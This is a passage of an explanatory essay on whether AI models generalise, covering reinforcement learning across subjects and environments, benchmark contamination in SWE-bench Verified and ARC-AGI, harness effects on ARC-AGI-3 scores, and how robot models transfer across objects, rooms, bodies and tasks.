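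### Six subjects

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested which subjects a model gets better at when it is trained on another in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*. They compiled Guru, a set of 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, tables and simulation (predicting what code will do without running it). They then trained six copies of one model, each on 3,000 problems from a different subject, and another copy on all 18,000.

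The model got better at mathematics, programming and science even when it practised something else, but it improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless it practised them directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model had seen a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so almost any practice helped it use what it knew. They suggest that it had to learn something new for the other three subjects. They did not vary the pretraining to check this, but the explanation fits the earlier finding that rare concepts remain hard.

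Training on harder mathematics problems raised the score on one mathematics competition from 52.1 to 58.4, but lowered the score on a simple programming test from 82.3 to 73.1. So a developer that concentrates on one skill can damage another. But the copy trained on all six subjects did about as well on each subject as the copy trained only on that subject, and sometimes better.

The final models were trained on the full collection of six subjects. Guru-7B scored 39.4 on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, but it had been trained on these puzzles. Three comparable models, trained mainly on mathematics and science, scored 1.0 or less. On two tests outside the six subjects, Guru-7B scored 35.8 and 18.6, slightly below one of those three models, which scored 39.6 and 19.8. The larger Guru-32B beat its rivals on both tests, though on one by only 0.2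 points. Training on six subjects produced models that did well across those subjects, but it is unclear whether it helped much beyond them.

### From one environment to hundreds

Most of the tests so far use single questions, but an agent has to take many steps and respond to what happens. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models in one of five environments and tested them in all five. The environments were an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game based on Minecraft, a simulated household and a simple grid world.

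Skills carried over very well within one environment. Practice on easy shopping tasks raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The shopping tasks form a *task family*, a group of tasks so alike that training on some of them is enough for the rest. Much less carried over to other environments. On average, the same model gained about 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others.

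Some pairs did much better than this average. Practice with the search engine raised the shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1, because a well-chosen search helps in both tasks. But practice in the grid world lowered it from 28.6 to 10.3, because the grid world lists the permitted actions at every step and the model had come to rely on that list.

Results from training on one environment are weak evidence about training on thousands, so studies that vary the number are more informative. For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 small environments by hand, each of which generates endless puzzles of one type, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku. They set 50 aside for testing and trained models on up to 256 of the others. Models trained on more environments consistently did better on the 50 unseen types. Training on all 400 also raised a small model's average on six outside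 tests of reasoning by 3.4 points, compared with 0.5 points from continuing its earlier training with over three times the computing power.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, separated the number of environments from the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each task. They measured loss as L = −ln(p), where p is the success rate on test tasks, and fitted

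L = K × D^(−α) + L∞.

D is the number of environments, tasks or attempts, and L∞ is the loss that remains however large D becomes. For an 8-billion-weight model on mathematics and code, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. If the model's success rate starts at 50% and L∞ is zero, doubling the environments raises it to about 59%, doubling the tasks to about 56%, and doubling the attempts to about 53%. When there were few environments, adding tasks hardly helped.

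Most of the benefit came from new "worlds", such as a different app or body of code, which had an α of 0.44. This supports the bet, since the programming and app tests used worlds that the model had not seen. But halving the avoidable loss takes almost five times as many worlds. The unseen worlds in these tests were also still software, so the result doesn't show whether practice with software helps a model to run a hospital ward.

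Other studies found smaller benefits from adding environments. In *ToolVerse* (2026), going from 100 to 422 environments raised the score on one outside test of tool use from 35.0% to 37.5%. *CUA-Gym* (2026) found a modest gain from using 80 computer-use environments instead of 10, with 3,000 recorded attempts in each case. Reusing environments well may matter as much as having more of them. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) chained environments together, so that the answer to one puzzle became the input to the next, and got about as much benefit from 50 environments as from 300 separate ones.

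The kind of variety in the training also matters. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), simulated robots that practised in more scenes did better in new scenes, and those that practised with more objects did better with new objects. Developers may therefore have to know in advance what kind of novelty a model will have to handle.

### Learning on the job

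Some work is hard to turn into a training environment. Patel points out in his 2026 essay that a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming task in parallel, but they can't all try the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would block them. Models can train on copies of websites instead, but nobody can build a copy of an election or a new business. The results may take years to arrive, and nobody can replay the events to find out which decision mattered.

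A model would have to learn such work from a small amount of real experience. It can do this within a conversation, but the memory needed grows with every word. Patel's example is Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, which stores about 320 kilobytes for each token it reads. A million tokens would take about 320 gigabytes for a single user. Newer designs compress this memory, so the figure is not a hard limit.

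The alternative is to put what the model has learned into its weights. Ordinary training needs too many examples for this. The programming tool Cursor does update a model from its users' behaviour, but that model learns only which edits people accept, and it learns this from over 400 million requests a day. Patel is more hopeful about *on-policy self-distillation*. After a week at the telephone company, the model has a long record of its work in its input. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model makes the same predictions without the record as it did with it. This method needs no grader, and it gives the model a signal for every token instead of one reward for the whole week.

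Patel's position has shifted. In December 2025 he called training on checkable results "doomed" if human-like learners were close. In 2026 he credited the same training with producing agents competent enough to start gaining real experience. This makes his dilemma much weaker, because companies could sensibly buy environments now to get models that learn on the job later. His doubt about timing remains, since he had estimated that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years.

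### A result that would decide it

The two sides make different predictions about one ratio, the gain on unfamiliar work divided by the gain on practised work. For Xi and colleagues' larger model, trained in one environment, it was 3.4 / 41, or about 8%. A developer could measure it again with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 environments, while keeping the model, the computing power and the number of tasks the same. People outside the company should choose the unfamiliar work, from whole occupations that the training left out.

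If the ratio climbed towards 100%, the bet on variety would be right, and developers could stop buying environments for each industry. If it levelled off at, say, 20%, each task family would still need its own training, and Patel's doubts would stand unless models could learn the remaining skills on the job. The telephone company could test that by giving a model and a new employee the same job for three months and comparing how much each improved between the first week and the last.

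## When a model does well on a new task, has it generalised?

Suppose the telephone company tests a new general model on 200 of its old complaint letters, and the model sorts 95% of them correctly. The model may have seen the answers in its pretraining data, which researchers call *contamination*, if the company once put the letters and their types on a public website. Or the developer may have trained the model on thousands of similar sorting jobs, perhaps in environments it bought. Or the model may have learned something about language and customers that carries over to work its developer never thought of. Only the last explanation would make the 95% a good guide to how the model will do on the company's next job, such as deciding which customers need a visit from an engineer.

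Further tests can separate the explanations, because each predicts different scores.

| Why the model scored 95% | Old letters with names, dates and amounts changed | Letters written after training | A job unlike any the developer trained for |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had seen the answers | Lower | Lower | Low |
| It had practised this kind of job | About 95% | About 95% | Low |
| It learned something that carries over | About 95% | About 95% | High |

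Practice is a legitimate way to improve a model, and a company that only wants to sort complaints need not care whether the model's skill came from practice or from something broader. The difference matters to a forecaster because practice costs money for every new family of tasks.

### Altered problems

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu, Linlu Qiu and colleagues gave four language models, including GPT-4, 11 familiar tasks and a version of each with a rule changed. The changed versions included adding numbers in base 9, writing code in a variant of Python that counts from 1 instead of 0, and judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The researchers also asked simple control questions, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (it is 20), to check that the models had understood the change. The models usually did better than chance on the changed versions,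 but consistently worse than on the originals, and often much worse. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at adding two-digit numbers in base 10 but made many mistakes in base 9, where 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62 because a column carries at nine.

Part of the models' skill evidently depended on the familiar form of a task. But most people who understand addition would also add more slowly and less accurately in base 9, so a lower score doesn't rule out some general ability.

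In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh, Keivan Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple made smaller changes. They turned 100 school mathematics problems from a popular test into templates with replaceable names and numbers, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models on them. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, got 87% of the original problems right but averaged 79% on the new versions. GPT-4o, a much larger model, did almost as well on the new versions as on the originals.

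The team also pointed out that Gemma's score varied by more than 12 percentage points between its best and worst sets of 100 problems, but chance alone could explain a gap that large. For a model that gets 79% right on average, chance can produce a standard deviation of up to √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100), or about four points, and the best and worst of 50 sets could then easily lie 18 points apart. Gemma's lower average is better evidence that it had memorised some of the originals.

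Another version added a sentence that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, the task is to count the kiwis a man picks over three days, and the added detail is that five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Many models subtracted those five from the total. Scores fell by 17.5 points for o1-preview, then OpenAI's best reasoning model, and by about 65 for the small Phi-3-mini. This is a real weakness, but it has little to do with contamination, because the extra sentence makes the problem harder as well as different.

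Apple's next paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), used puzzles that the researchers could make harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 discs and 1,023 for 10. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, beat ordinary models on medium-sized puzzles, but both scored zero beyond a certain size. The reasoning models' chains of thought also began to get shorter as the puzzles approached that size, and giving the models the solution method didn't help.

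Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists the language model Claude Opus as an author. He objected that some of the answers were too long to write. The Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs takes 32,767 moves. At ten tokens a move, that is over 300,000 tokens, and the models could write at most 64,000. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, models produced one that worked. He also noticed that the models scored zero for failing to solve some puzzles that have no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, there is no way to get everyone across.

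Both objections are correct, but they explain only some of the failures. Tower of Hanoi with ten discs needs about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit, and the models were already failing at that size. Some of that failure comes from the strict scoring, which marks the whole answer wrong if one move is wrong. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete all 1,023 moves in only 36% of its attempts (0.999¹⁰²³). Neither the token limit nor the strict scoring explains why Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing with three or more pairs is rare on the web. This would fit the earlier finding that image models do badly on concepts rare in their training data.

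Developers have since replaced every model tested in the three papers, and current models can write and run a Tower of Hanoi program. They can also handle some material newer than their training data. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model that summer, beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The model cannot have memorised that challenge. But the game is a sequel, and players have written a great deal about the original, so the run is poor evidence of how the model would do at an unfamiliar kind of game.

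### A benchmark with its answers on the internet

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of programming from August 2024, but it has contaminated problems and faulty tests. Each of its 500 problems comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the unrepaired code, and it succeeds if its repair passes tests it can't see. The reports, the code and the human repairs are public.

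In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the remaining failures. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another, the description covers one fault, but the tests check repairs to three.

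Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so an excellent programmer who had never seen the answers might score only about 84%. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's chain of thought included the detail that the project had added it around version 4.1. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score rose in six months, though earlier models may have solved some of them too.

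OpenAI looked for contamination directly by having GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced a repair from a fragment of the report. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of both the report and the repair when given only a problem's identification number. So models from three companies had been trained on at least some of the answers. The audit doesn't establish how many of their passes depended on that training, because a model that can reproduce a repair from memory might have been able to work it out anyway.

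Contamination can raise scores on a benchmark while faulty tests lower them. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that test too.

### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, set out to build a test that resists both memory and practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill at one task says little about intelligence, because a developer can buy any amount of skill with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. In simplified form, his measure for a single task is

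intelligence ∝ (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience),

averaged over many tasks. *Priors* are what the system knows at the start, *experience* is what it gets from practice, and *generalisation difficulty* is how far the test differs from the practice. AlphaGo had enormous skill, but it also had the work of its engineers and millions of practice games in the denominator. The measure thus charges a system for exactly the preparation that Brooks said people forget.

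In each puzzle of Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be, for example, to fill every closed shape with red. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside, so that people and machines start with similar prior knowledge. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the official test puzzles are private.

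The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. In May, leading models scored about 3%. The winning entry in that year's competition scored 24% using a small model that NVIDIA researchers had trained on artificial puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 45.1% in November, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

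The foundation itself doubts that this rise reflects what the test was meant to measure. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer can get round a private test. A model writes new puzzles of the same kind and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, few rules in the private set will be new to the model. The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its main evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received grids as digits with no mention of colours or of ARC, wrote "Green (3)" in its reasoning and used ARC's colour code correctly. This proves that the model had been trained on ARC data, as expected for a benchmark that has been public since 2019, but not that practice produced the score.

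A model can also score well and still handle some uses of these rules worse than others. *PotARCin* (2026), probably the nearest recent equivalent of the altered-problem studies, tested several uses of the same rule on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. Claude Opus 4.6 got 91.0% on inversion and 88.2% on editing, but only 71.5% on classification and 66.8% on defining the rule. It got 37.6% of whole tasks right, or 21.8% without a chain of thought. If a task counts only when every part is correct, the whole-task figure exaggerates the weakness, because five independent parts at 79% each would give 31%. The 66.8% for defining the rule is more informative. On the ordinary version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% five months after Opus 4.6 came out.

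### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the aim of the game. Each game has several levels, and later levels require the player to combine what was learned in earlier ones. There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for the annual competition.

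The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number a typical successful human player took. A model that needs 20 actions where people need 10 gets 25% for that level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and no game can contribute more than 100%.

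The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of about ten testers finished each game. An ordinary person would score much lower. OpenAI estimates from the published game records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

| Model | Tested | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
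| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

These are scores on the semi-private games. Newer models have passed 62.7% on the Standard harness. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports 70.31% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.17% for Claude Fable 5.2, although the Fable score comes from an earlier checkpoint that the company had tuned differently from the released model.

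### What the harness supplies

On ARC-AGI-3, the harness, or software around the model, mainly affects what the model can remember. Under the Standard harness, the model can keep its own notes, but it loses its hidden reasoning after every action. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time, and that the harness deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with *compaction*, in which the model summarises a conversation that has grown too long, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

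The Provider Adapter harness does the same for Astra, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The harness contains no strategies for the games. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its programming tool Codex, so they are specific to OpenAI's models but not to the benchmark. The 99.9% figure is therefore more realistic for a business that wants to know what Astra can do at work. The 62.7% figure is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same interface.

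TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. That is a fair point about how much memory matters, but the headline goes too far. GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially the same two settings in July and reached only 38.3%, on public games, which were easier for it than the semi-private ones. Most of the difference between 38.3% and 99.9% must come from the model.

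Other harnesses do include preparation for these games. A team at Duke University developed one with access to three public games. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* paper, this harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The harness is an example of Brooks's problem-specific structure, and it didn't transfer. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports using lighter preparation. A general agent framework and a 50-line guide to building a model of the game raised GPT-5.6 Sol's public score from 13.3% to 85.1%.

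Scores on the public games are no longer good evidence that a model has generalised. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) reports 100% on all 25 with Claude Opus 5 and a harness that makes the model write its theory of each game as a program and check it against what happens. *VISTA* (2026) reports 100% with the same model and a different harness, using 7,302 actions against a human reference of 17,135. Both results include the game that Opus 4.6 had failed with and without help. But Kepler's results are from final runs after development on the same games, and an earlier perfect run was invalid because the games' source code had leaked to the model. In the annual competition, one prize winner told ARC Prize that results on the public games were a poor guide to results on the hidden ones.

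### Did practice on similar games produce the rise?

Simple contamination is unlikely to explain Astra's results. The semi-private games are not on the web, and ARC Prize requires companies to delete the data from its tests. The foundation admits that some leakage is possible, but only a lot of leakage would explain 99.9%.

Practice is harder to rule out. A developer could generate thousands of small grid games with hidden rules and train a model on them, much as the foundation believes developers did with the older puzzles. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI or Anthropic did this. The foundation gave the private games different mechanics from the public ones, but both sets use the same grid, colours and controls, and someone who has played a thousand such games will know what to try first. A rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in under six months is fast enough to make one suspect this kind of training.

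There is also evidence of generalisation. The Decoder reports that the foundation attributed Claude Opus 5's lead in July to stronger logical reasoning, and that the model translated games into algebra without being asked to. Similarly, Astra took notes on objects, positions and plans in a compact notation that it made up for each game. Habits like these would be useful well beyond grid games, though practice on grid games could also have taught them.

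ARC Prize watches for overfitting by comparing public and semi-private scores, since a narrowing gap can mean that developers are tuning for the private games. This works less well when scores are near the maximum, because a model that has truly learned to play every game will also close the gap. It is also unclear which set is harder, since the foundation describes the public games as easier in its paper but harder in its current testing policy.

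*Continual-ARC* (2026) used newly written games as a different check. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 28 candidate games, each with its own mechanics and deliberately unlike the 25 public games. Claude Opus 5.5 then solved all 112 levels it played in the new games and all 100 it played in the public ones. A model merely tuned to the public games should have done worse on the new ones, but this evidence is limited because the same model wrote the new games, several of them are versions of well-known puzzles, and no person has played them. Kimi, a weaker model, solved 28% of the levels in both sets, but this match means little because the researchers used those scores to choose which games to keep.

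A reasonable guess is that practice helped the models with the format, but that they still had to discover each game's rules. Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It is unlikely to have done this by recalling other games. The ARC-AGI-3 results are therefore good evidence that models can learn quickly within a family of tasks, but weaker evidence that they can do so outside it.

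The foundation reaches a similar conclusion. It calls Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but does not claim that the model is AGI. The foundation's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a harsher view from outside researchers, who say the record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. This seems wrong for ARC-AGI-3, because the system prompt is a few sentences long and contains nothing about how the games work.

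### What would be convincing

Tasks written after a model's training has ended protect against contamination, provided the writers don't reuse old material. SWE-bench Verified never met this condition, because most of its repairs were public before the models tested on it existed.

Ensuring that no similar practice set exists is harder. Once testers publish 25 sample games, developers know what to practise and can easily generate more games like them. Testers could change the whole format each time, with a grid game one year and an unfamiliar accounting system the next, and keep it secret until the day of the test. Developers could help by also publishing the score of a version trained without any puzzle games.

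The third requirement is to measure the resources used in learning, and ARC-AGI-3 does only half of what Chollet's definition requires. It counts the actions a model takes inside a game but not the practice before it. Price is another partial measure. Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, whereas human testers received about $13 a game plus a $5 bonus for each one they solved. The price will probably fall, but a score reported without it gives no indication of how much computation went into each game.

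The telephone company could apply all of this on a small scale by inventing a new way of sorting complaints on Monday and giving the job to two models on Tuesday. Suppose both reach 95% accuracy, but the first needs 20 corrected letters and the second needs 4,000. At $2 a letter, the corrections cost $40 for the first model and $8,000 for the second. The company could hand over most of the small tasks that Patel had in mind if each cost $40, but it would keep its clerks if each cost $8,000.

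## Does each robot task need its own data?

A robot usually needs hundreds of examples to learn a new job, and a person has to produce them by moving a robot through the job. Language models can learn from web text, but nothing like it exists for movement. Physical Intelligence, a company that trains general models for robots, points out in its essay *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that nobody posts instructions online for moving your arm while you scrub a greasy pan. People already know how to do this but couldn't put it into words. Videos of people scrubbing pans don't record how hard they press.

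Robots also have different bodies. A recording of an arm with a two-fingered gripper doesn't show what a five-fingered hand should do. Robots practise slowly, too. A chess program can play thousands of games in the time a robot takes to fold a few shirts. Simulated robots practise faster, but simulators often get cloth, grease and friction wrong.

### Learning from demonstration

Suppose the telephone company wants a robot to pack a router and its cable into a box. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025), the roboticist Benjie Holson describes the usual way to teach a robot a task. An operator moves one pair of robot arms while a second pair copies them, or she steers the robot with a virtual reality headset and hand controllers. She repeats a 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times. Three hundred 20-second demonstrations come to 100 minutes of movement, not counting the time she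 spends unpacking the box after each one.

A neural network then learns to imitate her. Training adjusts its weights to make the average of

log π(a | o, ℓ)

as high as possible. Here o is what the cameras and joint sensors register, ℓ is an instruction such as "pack the router", a is the operator's movement over the next second or so, and π is the probability that the network gives to that movement. When the robot works alone, it predicts about a second of movement, carries out part of it and looks again. It can still drift into a situation that the operator never demonstrated, such as a cable caught under the router. Engineers then record more demonstrations of that situation and train again.

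Most developers now start from a *vision-language-action model*, a network pretrained on pictures and text that can also output movements. Pretraining already gives it some information about what a router is, so the demonstrations are needed mainly to train its movements.

Holson listed several weaknesses of these robots in 2025. Operators couldn't feel the forces on the robot's wrists or do much with its fingers except open and close them. The robots had no sense of touch, and he guessed from videos that they were precise to between one and three centimetres, though he linked to a video from the company Generalist that showed finer work. Folding towels suits such a robot because a camera can show whether the grip is good and an error of a centimetre hardly matters. Success with laundry was therefore weak evidence that the robots could handle keys and buttons.

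### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks thinks most companies building humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data. Engineers working with sound, pictures and text could build on long experience of recording them and playing them back to people elsewhere. Nobody has an established way to record and replay touch, yet Figure and Tesla plan to teach their humanoids manual skills from video of people at work.

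His best evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles with the one she finally gets, and takes about four times as long, even though she can still see and can still feel the forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of the relevant kind, including about 1,000 in each fingertip.

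The videos show how much people rely on touch, but they are weaker evidence about what a machine needs. The woman had used touch all her life and had hardly any practice without it, but she still lit the match. A robot that has never had touch might learn to get more information from its cameras.

Brooks also objects that most robots learn to turn what they sense directly into a movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Some robot models already met part of this objection by first choosing a step in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then choosing the movement, but they did not address touch. Brooks finds an experiment at MIT more promising. In it, a robot hand with touch sensors is fixed next to the operator's hand, so the computer can record her finger movements together with what the robot hand touches.

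### Peanut butter without touch

Holson designed 15 household challenges that he thought would require new techniques, including some that seemed to need a sense of force. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within about three months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Its robots turned a key in a lock and spread peanut butter without force sensors. Cameras close to the fingers showed the rubber on the gripper bending and the bread sinking under the knife. Holson told the magazine that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with vision and simple grippers.

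This is the best evidence against Brooks's claim that visual data can't be enough. But it doesn't prove Figure and Tesla right, because Physical Intelligence used demonstrations that include the robot's own movements, which a video of a person lacks. According to eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test*, Physical Intelligence found that adding human video roughly doubled performance in some new situations, but only after a model had trained on a lot of varied robot data.

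The robots were also unreliable, succeeding in 52% of attempts on average and completing 72% of the steps, by the company's own measurements. A medal requires only one uncut video of a success. The robots could not hang up a dress shirt, because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve, and they could peel an orange only with a tool, which is against the rules.

Each task needed its own data, but most needed less than nine hours of it. The company also trained an ordinary vision-language model on the tasks, without the earlier robot training. That model never completed a task and got through only 9% of the steps. Robot pretraining therefore transferred a great deal. If an operator costs $50 an hour (an invented figure), nine hours cost $450, close to the $500 that made a thousand software tools affordable in the earlier example. But a tool that fails half the time isn't worth much, and making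 it reliable takes more data.

### New objects and new rooms

Laboratories can reduce the data they each need to collect for a task by sharing it. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a collaboration between 21 institutions, pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. If each recording lasted 20 seconds, the collection would last about 5,600 hours, slightly less than a person is awake in a year. It is also less varied than its size suggests. According to *A tutorial note on collecting simulated data for vision-language-action models* (2025), 60% of the demonstrations consist of picking things up and putting them down.

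Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, trained a Physical Intelligence model for robots in homes on this collection and much other data. They had only about 400 hours of data from wheeled robots doing housework, recorded in about 100 homes. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including fixed robot arms, laboratory robots and captioned pictures from the web.

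They then took the robots to three real homes that were not in the training data and tested them on three tasks: putting items in a drawer, dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket. They ran ten trials for each task, and the robots made consistent progress on all three. The scores give credit for partial success, so a robot that puts half the dishes in the sink gets about 50%. No outside group took part in the test.

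In a more careful experiment in mock homes, the researchers trained versions of the model on between 3 and 104 locations while keeping the amount of data the same. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes, so a customer would gain little by recording demonstrations in her own kitchen. This result depended on data from sources other than the wheeled robots. A model trained only on wheeled-robot data did much worse, even when that data came from the test homes.

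Removing the web data made no clear difference to how well the robots did housework, but it made them worse at following instructions about kinds of object they had not handled before. Pictures from the web evidently helped them recognise objects, while data from other robots helped them move objects. All these tests used new rooms and objects but familiar chores.

### New bodies

Folding a shirt on an unfamiliar robot is harder. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a later Physical Intelligence model on shirt folding with small, light arms. They then tested it on folding shirts with a pair of much larger industrial arms, for which they had no laundry data. It succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6%.

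The model adapted its movements to the larger robot. On the small robot, operators tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but the model made the large arms grip from directly above, which suits their position better. The comparison with people is fair for first attempts. Presumably, most operators would improve after a few more shirts, while the model would need further training.

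Google DeepMind has reported a different kind of transfer, from one robot body to another. According to Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2*, a version of the company's Gemini Robotics 2 model can adapt to a completely new body in a few hours with fewer than 200 examples. That is little data, but someone still has to collect it for each body.

### New tasks

The π0.7 model can also do some short tasks for which nobody deliberately collected robot data, such as scooping rice into a cooker or wiping headphones. This seems to be because its training was varied. When the researchers removed the most varied fifth of the robot data, performance on new short tasks fell much more than when they removed a random fifth. This agrees with the experiments on language models, where adding environments helped more than adding tasks.

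The robot needs help with longer tasks. The company's best-known example is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. According to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026), the robot succeeded 5% of the time without guidance and 95% of the time when a person guided it with one instruction at a time, such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then used such instructions to train a second model to coach the robot. On five new tasks, the robot did about as well with this automatic coach as with a human one. The company still had to supply instructions for each task, but words are much easier to collect than movements.

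It is unclear how new the air fryer task was to the robot. The training data included two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it also included a public video of another robot arm opening one and placing a bottle inside. The company considers these episodes quite different from its test, but putting a bottle in the drawer is a lot like putting a sweet potato in it. Ai and colleagues admit that with so much data they can't say for certain which tasks are new. This is the contamination problem again, and here outsiders don't even have a standard benchmark for checking the company's results.

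π0.7 also learned partly from recordings of specialist models at work. Physical Intelligence had earlier trained these models separately to make espresso, build boxes and fold laundry. π0.7 matched the specialists on all these tasks and was faster at building boxes and folding some laundry. When trained without recordings of robots working on their own, it did worse. Like SimpleFold and the chess transformer, the general model drew on work that people had already done for particular problems.

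### How often robots succeed

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, while its success rate is between 60% and 80% on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot. A robot that completes each task 80% of the time will finish a job made up of five separate tasks about a third of the time (0.8⁵).

Google DeepMind's own results for Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, vary even more. The figures come from Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*.

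| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with Inspire hands | Picking an object off a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Picking an object off a table | 68.4% |
| | Picking an object off the floor | 45.7% |
| Humanoid with five-fingered Sharpa hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| | Closing a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Sealing a zip-lock bag | 40% |
| | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Using a dustpan | 32% |
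| Two fixed arms with simple grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Packing sets of tools | 78.9% |
| | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

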